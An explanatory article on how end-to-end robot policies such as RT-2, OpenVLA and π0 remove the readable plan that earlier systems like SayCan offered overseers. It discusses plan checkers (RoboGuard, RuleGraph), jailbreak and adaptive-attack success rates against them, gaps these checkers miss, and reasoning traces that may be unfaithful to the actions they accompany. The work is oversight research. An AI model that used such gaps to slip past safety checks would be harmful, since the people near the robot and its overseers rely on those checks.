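# Loss of a readable language plan in end-to-end robot policies that turn images and instructions into motor commands

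## What a written plan lets a person check, and what a learned robot policy is

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and outputs commands for a robot's motors. RT-2, OpenVLA and π0 are well-known examples, and all three can produce these commands without any intermediate step that a person could read. In earlier robot systems built on language models, such as SayCan and Code as Policies, the language model wrote out steps in words or code, which the robot then carried out. A person or a checking program could look at the steps and stop the robot before it moved.

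End-to-end VLAs close that gap. How much people lose as a result depends on what they could see in a written plan, since some dangerous mistakes never appeared there. Written plans are also still in use. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, mentions two general models that Google introduced in the autumn of 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which control robot arms by planning the task and then writing and running code. Of the 22 main VLAs that the survey compares side by side, ten predict something besides actions, and for at least two of them the extra output is a forecast of future observations, which nobody can read as text.

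### Policies, action chunks and control rates

A policy is the function that picks a robot's next action from its observations and instructions. Most VLAs are policies built from a vision-language model, a network trained on web images and text that can answer questions about pictures. Engineers train this model further on recordings of robots doing tasks, usually under human remote control, until it outputs actions.

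Slightly simplified, the definition that Kadam and Parsa give for such a policy $\pi$ is

$$(I, \ell, q) \;\xrightarrow{\;\pi\;}\; A = (a_1, \dots, a_H).$$

Here $I$ stands for the current camera images, $\ell$ for the instruction, and $q$ for the robot's joint and gripper readings. The output $A$ is an action chunk, a sequence of $H$ motor commands that the policy predicts together and the robot then executes. Engineers train an end-to-end policy as a single mapping from these inputs to motor commands, without requiring a readable intermediate step.

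A design with a step in the middle, $z$, splits the work between two policies:

$$(I_{\text{so far}}, \ell) \;\xrightarrow{\;\pi_{\text{high}}\;}\; z, \qquad (I, q, z) \;\xrightarrow{\;\pi_{\text{low}}\;}\; A.$$

The high-level part takes the instruction and the images so far and chooses $z$, and the low-level part turns $z$ into movement. If $z$ is a sentence such as "pick up the knife", an overseer can read it, but it may instead be a path drawn on the camera image or a picture of the desired result. The low-level part does not receive the instruction $\ell$. Its only information about the task comes through $z$, so a person who reads $z$ has read everything the low-level part receives about the task. Real systems often depart from this design, and how much a person can learn from $z$ depends on how far they depart.

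The control rate is the number of commands the robot receives per second, in hertz. It can be much higher than the rate at which the model runs. By the survey's figures, the largest RT-2 runs one to three times a second and OpenVLA about six, while π0 takes 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk on a desktop graphics card and supports control at up to 50 hertz, or one command every 20 milliseconds. That is far too fast for a person to approve each command. Slowing the robot down would not help much. DeepThinkVLA, a policy that Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) study in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, outputs chunks of ten actions with seven numbers each. An overseer who paused it before every chunk would have to work out from seventy numbers where the gripper was going.

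Chunks also determine how long the robot acts on old information. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) distinguishes two horizons. The prediction horizon is the number of actions the model generates from one observation, and the execution horizon is the number the robot carries out before the model plans again. A longer execution horizon can make the motion smoother and requires fewer runs of the model, but the robot reacts more slowly when something in the room changes, as *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) points out.

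Researchers test many of these policies on LIBERO (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a set of 130 simulated tabletop tasks with instructions in words. High scores on LIBERO are somewhat suspect. OpenVLA and π0 both score above 90% on the standard tasks, but Kadam and Parsa report that both dropped to 0% when testers moved the objects slightly from their training positions.

### What an overseer can do with a plan

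A language plan is a list of steps, written in words or code before the robot acts, that a person or program can read and change. Suppose someone tells a one-armed robot to put a knife in a drawer while another person sits with a hand resting on the table. A reasonable plan has four lines: open the drawer, pick up the knife, put the knife in the drawer, close the drawer.

The simplest way to use the plan is to read its four short lines before the robot moves. This takes a few seconds and requires no training in robotics.

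A program can also test the plan against rules. Some tests are mechanical, such as checking that the robot's only gripper will be empty when it reaches for the drawer handle. A plan that has the robot pick up the knife first would fail. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, describe a planner called RuleGraph that simulates each candidate plan and rejects a grab when the robot's hands are already occupied or the object is somewhere else. It then applies safety rules in plain language, such as "never touch a person while holding a knife". The condition matters because a flat ban on touching people would stop a robot from doing many harmless and useful things.

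Other checkers translate the rules into temporal logic, a formal notation for what must always, never or eventually happen. *Physical AI* (2026) describes one of these, RoboGuard (Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), which has two stages. First, a language model that has no access to the user's prompt turns general safety rules into constraints for the scene at hand. A second component then resolves any conflict between the plan and those constraints, departing as little as possible from the user's wishes. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that under the worst jailbreaks (prompts crafted to get a model past its safety training), RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that were carried out from over 92% to below 3%.

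Rule checks still miss hazards, especially in long requests. Taheri and colleagues gave RoboGuard an instruction that mixed harmless chores with leaving an oven on and its door open, and RoboGuard allowed the oven step. SafePlan, another checker, refused the whole request, including the part about putting an oven mitt on the counter. With a written plan, a person can strike out one line and keep the others. RuleGraph automates this by splitting the instruction into parts, judging each part in the context of the whole, and planning only for the legitimate ones. When a draft breaks a rule, the planner receives the objection and revises the draft. On RoboGuard's benchmark, no attack succeeded against RuleGraph, and it completed 98.57% of the tasks. On 97 long mixed instructions, again no attack succeeded, and it completed 83.51%. RuleGraph works from a symbolic description of the room, a list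 of objects and their states, so these scores don't measure how well an arm would carry out the plans.

Finally, a written plan helps engineers find the cause of a failure. If the robot has wrongly put a phone in the drawer and its plan reads "pick up the phone", it misinterpreted the request. If the plan reads "pick up the knife", the engineers should check the vision system or the arm. A policy that writes no plan gives them no such starting point. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the practical drawbacks of end-to-end designs, because a robot that cannot give its user a reason for an action is harder to debug, trust and work with.

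### Goal errors, step errors and motion errors

The knife task can go wrong in three ways that matter for oversight.

In a goal error, the robot pursues the wrong object or aim, for example by putting the person's phone in the drawer and leaving the knife on the table. In a step error, the robot has the right aim but takes a wrong or forbidden step toward it, for example by picking up the knife and offering it to the person. In a motion error, the robot carries out the right step dangerously, for example by taking the knife to the drawer, as asked, on a path that runs straight through the hand on the table.

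A person can spot both goal errors and step errors in the wording of a plan. "Pick up the phone" is plainly not what anybody asked for, and "hand the knife to the person" is just as easy to notice. Formal checkers sort such cases in much the same way. The checker in *SafeInferCom* (2026) compares a plan with a written specification of the task and labels it unsafe, safe but short of the goal, or valid. It would label the phone plan safe but short of the goal, and it would label the knife plan unsafe if someone had written a rule against handing over the knife.

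A written plan usually doesn't show an error in the robot's motion. "Put the knife in the drawer" could describe many paths, so the plan has the same wording whether the blade moves safely or passes through a person's hand. Only a plan with more physical detail would help, such as code that lists the points the gripper will pass through or caps its speed. Even then, a reader would have to compare those points with the position of the hand.

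*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robot manipulation by Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), similarly separates mistakes about the task and the scene from bad ordering of steps, and both of these from plans that lack a collision-free path or a stable grasp. They argue that a valid plan does not by itself guarantee safe motion, contact or force. This is partly because planners simplify, so a planner may record that a knife is "reachable" but omit the cup or hand in the way. Engineers therefore handle collisions with a separate check at the level of motor commands. Taheri and colleagues describe one such system, VLSA, which models the gripper and the obstacle as ellipsoids. It corrects the policy's command only when a collision is imminent, and would work the same way without a written plan.

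Losing the plan therefore matters most for catching goal errors and step errors, and less for catching motion errors, which the plan hardly covered.

Even a correct written plan can lead to the wrong action. The robot may write "pick up the knife" but take the phone because its vision system has attached the word "knife" to the phone. Neither a careful reader nor a formal checker would notice this error from the text alone. *SafeInferCom* explicitly excludes this case from its guarantee, along with anything that the symbolic model leaves out and any failure of perception or physical execution. A plan can also become outdated after it passes a check, for example if the person moves a hand into the open drawer. *Physical AI* makes validity depend on whether the rules and information behind a check stay true while the robot acts.

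### Readable, influential and faithful

Many newer VLAs produce text, called a reasoning trace, before they act. The trace may describe a plan, the current step or the objects in view. It resembles the older written plan, but whether it can serve the same purpose depends on three properties that people easily confuse.

A text is readable if a person can understand it, as when a screen on the robot shows "moving the knife to the drawer". It is influential if changing it changes what the robot does. For example, when someone edits "knife" to "spoon", the arm goes for the spoon. It is faithful to the degree that it reflects the process that produced the action. For example, "waiting, because a hand is near the knife" is faithful if the hand caused the policy to wait.

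None of these properties guarantees the others. The line on the screen could be readable but come from a separate captioning program that has no connection to the arm. Some VLAs pass a latent, a vector of numbers, from a slow reasoning network to a fast one that moves the robot. The latent steers the arm, but no person can read it. Researchers can also train a small decoder, called a probe, to turn a policy's internal activity into symbols; Xu and colleagues cite one built on OpenVLA. The symbols may reflect the policy's internal state quite well, but editing them wouldn't change how the robot moves, because the robot doesn't use them as input.

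A text with some influence and little faithfulness is the most likely to mislead an overseer. Suppose the trace reads "pick up the knife and keep clear of the hand", but the policy uses only the name of the object. An engineer who changed "knife" to "spoon" would see the arm pick up the spoon and might conclude that the whole text controlled the motion, even though the words about the hand had no effect on the arm's path. Because influence can vary from phrase to phrase, a test has to change the part of the text that the overseer means to rely on.

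Influence is easier to test than faithfulness. An experimenter changes the words, holds everything else fixed and watches the robot, which is broadly what Trinh and colleagues do when they rename objects in DeepThinkVLA's reasoning. Faithfulness is a claim about causes inside the network, and a sensible-sounding explanation is weak evidence for it. In RuleGraph, the planner explains how each plan avoids harm, but Taheri and colleagues withhold that explanation from the component that judges the plan, so that a persuasive justification cannot make up for a dangerous step.

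The following sections cover the main designs, starting with robots that planned in text or code. For each design, they explain which errors an overseer can see before the robot moves and whether what the overseer sees controls what the robot does.

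## SayCan and Code as Policies: robots that planned in text or code

In 2022 researchers at Google described two ways to let a language model plan for a robot. SayCan picks steps from a fixed list of short phrases, and Code as Policies writes a program. The researchers welcomed the readable text, but they used it mainly because robots of the time needed it. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) reports that a robot completed none of 101 tasks when users' full requests were fed straight into a learned policy of the kind SayCan uses for single skills.

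### How SayCan chooses a step

SayCan ran on a wheeled, one-armed robot in an office kitchen. The robot had a list of skills, such as "pick up the sponge" and "go to the table". Each skill had a text label, a policy that carried it out, and a function that estimated its chance of success in the current situation.

SayCan's language model, Google's PaLM, computes how probable each label on the list is as the next line of the plan. That probability is the skill's usefulness score. A model that writes the plan freely, instead of scoring listed skills, may suggest a vacuum cleaner for a spilled drink even if the robot can't operate one.

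Usefulness isn't enough, because the most useful skill may be impossible from where the robot stands. For skills such as picking things up, SayCan therefore also uses a value function, a network that estimates from the camera image how likely the skill is to succeed if the robot starts it now. Ahn and colleagues trained this network by trial and error in simulation, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. SayCan multiplies the two numbers and selects the skill with the highest product:

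$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; p(\ell_\pi \mid i)\; p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the list of skills, $\ell_\pi$ is the label of skill $\pi$, $i$ is the user's instruction together with the steps so far, $s$ is the current situation, and $c_\pi$ is the event that the skill succeeds. Multiplying is reasonable if a failed skill makes no progress and a successful skill makes progress with the probability the language model assigned to it.

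Suppose a user says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" and no sponge is in reach. The numbers below are invented, except the 0.10 for "done", which SayCan uses.

| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the sponge | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.045 |
| find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| go to the table | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.076 |
| done | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

The language model alone would choose "pick up the sponge" too early, and the robot would close its gripper on empty air. SayCan multiplies the language model's score for each skill by the skill's chance of success, and "find a sponge" gets the highest product. The robot carries out that skill, and SayCan adds its label to the text and scores the skills again. Once the robot is in front of a sponge, the chance of picking it up rises, and "pick up the sponge" gets the highest product. The loop ends when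 "done" does.

An overseer of this loop can read the next step and the scores of the alternatives, but the later steps don't exist yet. That makes it harder to catch steps in the wrong order. In the knife example, the overseer would see "pick up the knife" and have to remember that the drawer was still closed.

Some of the scores are also less informative than they appear. Ahn and colleagues fixed the chance of success for putting an object down at 1.0, reasoning that the language model already put picking up before placing. A score of 1.0 for "put down the glass" therefore doesn't mean that the robot has looked for a free spot on the counter.

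The words control which skill the robot performs. The policy for picking things up receives the camera image and the skill's label, converted into a vector, but not the user's request. This is a text bottleneck, a design in which the part that moves the robot gets the task only through readable text. Some later systems also pass text between layers, though often alongside other information.

### Correct plans and completed tasks

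Ahn and colleagues measured planning and execution separately. Three people judged whether the chosen steps would fulfil the request, and three judged from the robot's behaviour whether it had done so. For either to count as a success, at least two of the three had to say yes. The researchers tested the robot in a real kitchen and in the mock kitchen where its skills had been trained.

| Tasks | Correct plan | Task completed |
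|---|---|---|
| All 101 instructions, mock kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| All 101 instructions, real kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| 15 instructions that spelled out the steps, real kitchen | 93% | 47% |
| 21 drawer requests | 100% | 33% |

The gap between the planning and execution columns comes from the robot's skills. Moving to the real kitchen lowered planning success by only three percentage points but execution success by 14, because the language model's task was much the same in both rooms while the arm faced unfamiliar surroundings. The drawer tasks show this most clearly. Every plan was correct, but a reader could not have predicted from the line "open the drawer" that the robot would often fail to open it wide enough to put anything in, or fail to close it completely. The robot never succeeded when asked to put both a Coke and a Pepsi in the drawer.

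Ahn and colleagues attributed 65% of the planning errors to the language model and the other 35% to the estimates of success. On long requests, the model often selected "done" too early, for example after bringing one of two objects. It also struggled with negation, as in "bring me a snack that isn't an apple". A person who knew the request could have spotted either mistake by reading the plan.

### What a program shows

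A fixed list of skills limits what a user can ask for. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "put the apple down when you see the orange", which makes a movement depend on something the camera has not yet detected. A planner that only selects skills can't do this unless somebody has built a skill for it. Liang, Huang and colleagues instead had a language model write Python code that calls functions engineers supply for perception and movement.

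A program in this style, invented here for illustration, might look as follows, with speeds in metres per second:

```python
# drive forward slowly until you see the sponge, then pick it up
while not detect_object("sponge"):
    robot.set_velocity(x=0.05, y=0, z=0)
robot.set_velocity(x=0, y=0, z=0)
robot.pick(get_pos("sponge"))
```

The first line is the user's request, written as a comment. `detect_object` and `get_pos` are perception calls, the `while` loop keeps checking the camera, and `set_velocity` and `pick` move the robot. Like a SayCan plan, the program specifies the target, but it also specifies the speed and the condition for stopping.

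The extra detail exposes errors that the sentence "find a sponge" would hide. If there is no sponge, this robot will keep driving until it hits something, because the loop has no time limit and no check for obstacles. A programmer can see that in a few seconds and add a limit.

Engineers can also restrict the program before it runs. Liang and colleagues rejected any code that imported other software or used Python's commands for running text as code, and they let the rest call only functions they had chosen. These restrictions protect the computer more than the people in the room, because a program that passes them can still drive the robot into a wall. But they make it fairly easy to add physical limits. If `set_velocity` is the only way to drive, an engineer can cap the speed inside that function, and no generated program can exceed it.

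Generated code can also be tested. Liang and colleagues wrote 37 small robotics problems, such as checking whether one box lies inside another, and ran the generated functions against tests written by people. The best model passed 95% when it could split a problem into smaller functions and write each separately, and 81% when it had to write everything in one piece. Splitting makes the top-level program short and clear, but an overseer also has to read the helper functions the model writes afterward, because they may contain errors. Passing tests on sample problems doesn't show that the next program will be right, and Liang and colleagues say nobody can tell that in advance.

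Researchers are still developing this approach. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) lists several successors, including a coding agent that controls a physical robot and revises its programs after seeing the results. *CaP-X* (2026) tested 12 models and found that they succeeded less often as the researchers took away high-level functions designed by people. This is a problem for oversight because a call such as `pick` hides nearly all of the movement, while a program built from low-level commands shows more of it but is more likely to fail. Repeated attempts with feedback made up for much of the difference in success rate.

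### Feedback in words

SayCan had no direct way to detect that a skill had failed. If the sponge slipped out of the gripper, the next line of the plan could still be written as if the robot were holding it. After each step, *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added to the planner's text whether the last skill had succeeded, which objects were visible, and sometimes a person's answer to a question. In 120 kitchen runs, some of which people disrupted on purpose, the share of completed tasks rose from 30.8% with SayCan to 60.4% with *Inner Monologue*. The system relied on a person to supply the list of visible objects.

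The reports help an overseer catch perception errors that a plan alone may not reveal. If the robot has mistaken a phone for a knife and lists a knife but no phone among the visible objects, anyone looking at the table can see that the list is wrong. However, Huang and colleagues found that the planner sometimes ignored the reports and proposed skills involving objects that weren't there.

### Testing a plan against rules

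RoboGuard, the two-stage checker mentioned earlier, is one example of a program that tests such plans. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues built it for a wheeled robot with a language-model planner (*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, 2025). The language model that writes the temporal-logic constraints receives general rules such as "do not harm humans", a list of the robot's possible actions, and a map of the places and objects the robot has found so far.

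Suppose the map shows a person in region 3. The model might then write

$$G(\neg\,\text{goto(region\_3)}),$$

where $G$ means "always" and $\neg$ means "not", so the robot must never drive to region 3. Other constraints concern order. For example, $G(a \rightarrow F\,b)$ requires that whenever $a$ happens, $b$ eventually follows, which can express that a robot entering a doorway must leave it again.

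RoboGuard joins all the constraints into one formula and converts it into an automaton, which changes state as it reads each step of the plan. If the automaton ends in an acceptable state, RoboGuard passes the plan on; otherwise it replaces the plan with behaviour that satisfies the constraints. For example, a plan might visit regions 1, 2 and 3 in that order. The first two steps leave the automaton in an acceptable state, but the third moves it into a rejecting one, so RoboGuard replaces the plan.

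Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with seven kinds of harmful request, including blocking an emergency exit and driving into a person, each worded ten ways in three simulated settings. The fall from over 92% to below 3% reported earlier was for the strongest jailbreak prompts prepared in advance, and the robot still completed all the harmless tasks. Attackers who could see RoboGuard's internal workings and adapt to them succeeded 5.2% of the time. On a physical robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests, every one of which had got through without it.

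RoboGuard's second stage is proven to output only plans that satisfy the constraints. The remaining failures therefore come from constraints that the language model omitted or got wrong, for instance by not recognising that a hammer can serve as a weapon. Translating rules into logic is hard even for stronger models. In *SENTINEL*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models translate plain-language safety rules into temporal logic. In results that include models from 2026, GPT-5.5 produced a formula equivalent to the correct one 71% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 76% of the time. The check depends just as much on the robot's map. In one RoboGuard trial the map contained no people at first, so the checker had no constraint to apply until the robot found somebody. If the robot had overlooked that person, the check would have passed a collision course.

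The Safety Chip, another checker, which *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes, tests each action as the planner proposes it. This would suit a system like SayCan that never writes a full plan in advance. *SAGE* (2026) compares each step with a symbolic record of the room, without using a language model, and blocks impossible steps, such as putting an object into a closed container. In tests on 305 simulated household tasks, this made more plans valid but didn't improve how well they matched the goal. A rule checker like this can catch impossible steps, but catching a plan with the wrong goal usually takes a reader who knows what the user wanted.

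### The objection that plans never covered movement

All of these checks cover only the name of a skill or function. The force, speed and path of the movement are usually set at a lower level, even when the plan is written in code. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) points out that in earlier code-writing systems, a skill executes a straight-line or learned movement regardless of obstacles.

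This leads to the objection that if the plan never described the movement, a policy without a plan loses very little. SayCan supports this objection. Its skill for picking things up was already a neural network that turned camera images into arm movements, which nobody could read in advance. Ahn and colleagues trained it on 68,000 demonstrations by human operators and 12,000 successful runs by the robot, leaving out recordings that people had marked as unsafe because the robot hit something. So whatever safety the movement had came from the training data. For putting objects down, they used a hand-built routine that lowered the gripper until it touched a surface and then let go.

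Newer tests also show how much can go wrong when a robot carries out a plan. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, about 90% of the plans from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 obeyed the safety rules. When the models had to choose detailed actions in a simulator, only 67% and 55% of their runs, respectively, were safe. The two tests used different simulators and tasks, so these figures don't measure a drop in safety from planning to acting. Still, Zhan and colleagues trace many of the unsafe runs to details that a plan leaves out, such as the exact coordinates sent to the arm, and to controllers that don't check for danger during a movement.

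The objection is right about motion errors, but plans did reveal other errors. In SayCan's mock kitchen tests, about 26 of every 100 tasks failed, and 16 of those failures began with a wrong plan. In the real kitchen, about 40 of every 100 failed, 19 of them with a wrong plan. These rough counts assume that no wrong plan succeeded by luck. A careful reader could in principle have caught roughly half of the failures from the text. Many were harmless, such as stopping after the first of two drinks, so this is not an estimate of accidents prevented.

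RoboGuard's results are better evidence about danger. The checker could block even driving into a person, which sounds like a motion error, because the plan included a step that took the robot to where the person was. A list of wheel speeds would have contained no such step to test. Zhan and colleagues left agents built on vision-language models out of their plan tests because such agents typically don't produce a plan or formula that the checker could read.

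An overseer also loses more without a plan when the request is longer and vaguer, because the robot then has to make more decisions itself, and a written plan would have shown them. For "pick up the sponge", a plan would only repeat the instruction. SayCan got all 15 of its single-step requests right in the mock kitchen, but 27% of its plans for requests that needed many steps were wrong.

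## RT-2, OpenVLA and π0: policies that output motor commands without a plan

In SayCan, a large language model chose each step and a much smaller network moved the arm. The smaller network was trained only on robot data, so it lacked the language model's general knowledge about objects. In *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), researchers at Google DeepMind removed this division by training one model to turn a camera image and a request directly into arm commands. They introduced the name "vision-language-action model" for this kind of system.

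The written plan disappeared in stages. Only an experimental variant of RT-2 could write one. OpenVLA, released in 2024, was trained on robot data in which the only correct output was a motor command. π0, released later that year, doesn't produce its commands as text.

### RT-2: motor commands in the form of text

A language model produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Brohan and colleagues used some of these tokens for movement. An RT-2 command has eight parts: a flag for ending the episode, three numbers for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its rotation, and one for how far the gripper extends. RT-2 divides the range of each quantity except the flag into 256 equal bins and represents each value by its bin number. A command is then eight integers, which the model learns to predict the same way it learns to predict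 the words of a caption.

Brohan and colleagues give "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255" as one example of a command. The table shows what each number means if the bins run from 0 to 255, with zero movement in the middle.

| Part of the command | Integer | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| End-of-episode flag | 1 | Probably "carry on", since all the printed examples begin with 1 |
| Position, x | 128 | Almost no movement |
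| Position, y | 124 | 3% of the largest possible step, in the negative direction |
| Position, z | 136 | 7% of the largest step, in the positive direction |
| Rotation about x | 121 | 5% of the largest turn, negative |
| Rotation about y | 158 | 24% of the largest turn, positive |
| Rotation about z | 111 | 13% of the largest turn, negative |
| Gripper | 255 | One end of its range |

The command shifts the gripper slightly, tilts it and moves its fingers to one extreme. In the paper, it belongs to a training example for the request "I'm hungry", in which the robot is about to pick up a chocolate bar. None of the eight integers refers to chocolate, and the same command could have started a reach for a phone lying in the same place. The output is text that anybody with the key can decode, but it describes only a small movement over the next fraction of a second.

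RT-2 could still use words after it learned to control robots. Brohan and colleagues trained it on a mixture of web data, such as questions about pictures, and recordings that 13 robots had made in an office kitchen over 17 months. The mixture worked better than robot data alone, probably because it kept the model from forgetting what it had learned from the web. But when RT-2 controlled a robot, they let it choose only from the action tokens, since the motors can't use any others. An overseer could still ask the model what it saw on the table, but the answer would come from a separate run, and the commands would not depend on it.

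The largest RT-2 model had 55 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), too many to run on a robot's own computer. It ran in a data centre and produced one to three commands per second. A version with 5 billion parameters produced about five per second.

### The RT-2 variant that wrote a plan

Brohan and colleagues also trained one RT-2 model for a few hundred more steps on examples that added a short phrase, labeled "Plan:", before the integers labeled "Action:". One example pairs "I'm hungry" with the plan "pick rxbar chocolate" and the command decoded above. After this training, the model wrote its own plans. When asked for a drink, it wrote "pick 7up can" and then a command.

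These phrases resemble SayCan's skill labels and reveal the same kind of mistake. If somebody had asked for water, "pick 7up can" would have shown that the robot had the wrong goal before the gripper closed. But like SayCan's text, each phrase shows only the next step, so mistakes in the order of steps are harder to spot.

The evidence for this variant was purely qualitative. Brohan and colleagues observed that it could handle more complicated requests and showed pictures of a few successful runs. They did not report how often it succeeded with and without the plan, or what the arm did if somebody changed the plan. The plan could influence the command because the model writes the plan first. But the model also has the request and the image as input while it writes the command, so it could choose the right object without using the plan. The variant shows that a VLA can write a sensible plan,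 but not whether an overseer should rely on one. Later policies such as ECoT made writing plans a main part of their training.

### OpenVLA: seven tokens per step

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that anyone can download, built by researchers at Stanford and several other institutions. The model keeps RT-2's method of writing movements as tokens but drops the flag for ending an episode. Each step consists of seven tokens: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper.

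The developers also changed how they set the bins, spreading all 256 for each quantity between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data so that a few extreme movements would not make every bin wider. This also caps the size of each step, because OpenVLA has no token for a movement outside that range, but it doesn't limit where a series of small steps can take the gripper.

OpenVLA learned from 970,000 robot demonstrations, and its developers scored it only on the action tokens. Unlike RT-2, it did not practice answering questions in words during this training. Across 29 tasks, OpenVLA succeeded 16.5 percentage points more often than RT-2-X, a 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2 trained on data from many robots. But the lack of practice with language may have hurt OpenVLA on tests involving unfamiliar objects, instructions and concepts from the internet, where RT-2-X did better.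 *OpenVLA* attributes that result to RT-2-X's larger web training and to the web data that its developers kept in the training mixture.

OpenVLA drops RT-2's termination flag, which also matters for oversight. SayCan could select "done" and RT-2 could end an episode, but all seven of OpenVLA's tokens describe movement or the gripper, so it can only approximate stopping with a series of movements close to zero.

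### π0: a second of movement at a time

OpenVLA produces one command at a time, about six times a second, which is too slow for tasks such as folding a shirt with two arms. Physical Intelligence's *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) starts with PaliGemma, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, and adds a network of 300 million parameters called the action expert. The action expert draws on PaliGemma's internal activity and produces 50 commands at once, as decimal numbers instead of tokens.

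π0 generates these numbers by flow matching, a method that gradually turns random noise into a movement. In training, the researchers take a recorded action chunk $A$ and mix it with noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape. The amount of noise depends on $\tau$, which runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the recorded movement). The network $v_\theta$ receives the mixture and the observation $o$, which consists of the camera images, the instruction and the joint readings. It learns to predict the direction from the noise to the recorded movement:

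$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon, \qquad \text{loss} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o) - (A - \epsilon)\big\rVert^2.$$

(Black and colleagues print the target as $\epsilon - A$, but the rule they use to generate movements requires $A - \epsilon$.) When the robot is running, π0 starts from pure noise and takes ten steps in the predicted direction:

$$A^{\tau+0.1} = A^{\tau} + 0.1\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o).$$

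Suppose the right value for one joint is 0.8 and the noise starts at −0.4, a difference of 1.2. If the network predicts the direction perfectly, each step adds a tenth of that difference, or 0.12, and the value reaches 0.8 after ten steps. π0 does this for every number in the chunk at once.

Starting from noise helps when there are several good ways to move. A gripper might pass a cup on the left or the right, but a network that learned to output a single best guess could average the two and hit the cup. With flow matching, different noise can lead to different complete movements. The robot may therefore move differently on two runs with the same image and instruction, so an observer can't be sure from one run what it will do on the next. Each of the ten steps only produces a less noisy version of the same list of numbers, so the steps aren't a plan in any useful sense.

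At 50 commands per second, a chunk of 50 commands lasts one second. The robot carries out the first 25, half a second of movement, without adjusting them to new images, and then π0 generates a new chunk. On slower arms, which take 20 commands per second, a chunk lasts 2.5 seconds and the robot carries out the first 0.8 seconds of it. Black and colleagues give every command 18 numbers so that the same model can fit all their robots. A chunk therefore contains 900 numbers, of which a robot with two six-jointed arms and two grippers uses 700.

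π0 also ran under a separate planner in some experiments. For tasks such as clearing a table, Black and colleagues had another vision-language model break "bus the table" into instructions such as "pick up the napkin", and compared this arrangement to SayCan. They tested it on clearing a table, setting a table and bagging groceries, with ten runs of each. π0 improved most when a human expert supplied the steps, and less when the other model did. Clearing a table of 12 objects took around 30 instructions, and an overseer could have read every one of them. So π0 could work with a readable plan and even benefited from one, but it didn't need one to move.

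### Newer versions

Newer versions of OpenVLA also output their actions as continuous numbers. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes OpenVLA-OFT, which replaces the layer that chose action tokens with a small network that outputs the numbers directly. According to Xu and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT also predicts all the steps of an action chunk together. Another version, OpenVLA-OFT+, lets the instruction adjust how the model processes the image.

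These changes make OpenVLA's commands less like text, but other models have brought back readable steps. π0's successor, π0.5, chooses a step in words before it generates a movement. In April 2026, Physical Intelligence released another model in the series, which *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents as a "steerable" general-purpose robot model. Google DeepMind's newer robot models, the Gemini Robotics family, can also separate choosing a step from carrying it out.

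### Why developers gave up the plan

One reason was that RT-2 generalised better than its predecessor, RT-1, a 35-million-parameter policy trained on the same robot data. The two performed about equally well on familiar tasks, but RT-2 succeeded roughly twice as often with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. On requests that relied on knowledge from the web, such as moving a can to "the person with glasses", the best RT-2 model succeeded more than three times as often as RT-1.

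These results are good evidence for putting web knowledge into the network that moves the arm, but much weaker evidence for removing the plan, because RT-1 didn't produce one either. Brohan and colleagues did not compare RT-2 with a version of SayCan that used an equally capable model for each skill.

Developers also wanted to remove the fixed list of skills. RT-2 accepts any sentence, including "move apple to 3", for which nobody had built a skill. But Brohan and colleagues found that web training taught RT-2 no new physical movements. It could only apply the movements in its robot data to new objects and places. An overseer could read SayCan's list of skills, but RT-2 has no such list, and its limits depend on what 13 robots did in a kitchen.

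Dexterity was a stronger reason, particularly for π0. Flattening a crumpled shirt or twisting a gripper to grasp a large plate is hard to describe in useful written steps. π0 learned such movements from about 10,000 hours of demonstrations, and it folded shirts almost perfectly in tests where OpenVLA, trained on the same data, struggled. As with SayCan's skills, a written plan would have left this detail to the controller anyway.

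Finally, writing a plan would add a delay, and *OpenVLA* shows how much a delay can reduce a robot's success rate. The developers compressed the model in two ways to save memory. With 8-bit compression, it predicted actions on recorded data about as accurately as before, but it ran at only 1.2 commands per second on the test computer, while the robot in the training data took five. Its success rate fell from 71.3% to 58.1%. With 4-bit compression, it ran at three commands per second and succeeded 71.9% of the time. OpenVLA writes seven tokens per command, so a ten-token plan before every command would more than double its output.

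But a robot doesn't need a new plan for every motor command. "Pick up the napkin" may stay valid for several seconds, and π0's planner could supply steps like this without interrupting each movement. Most of these reasons support using a large, learned controller. They would justify omitting the plan only if the robot never had time to write one.

### What an overseer loses

Without a written plan, an overseer loses the ability to preview the task, check its steps against rules, correct them in words, and find the cause of a failure. The earlier example of the knife and the drawer shows these losses most clearly.

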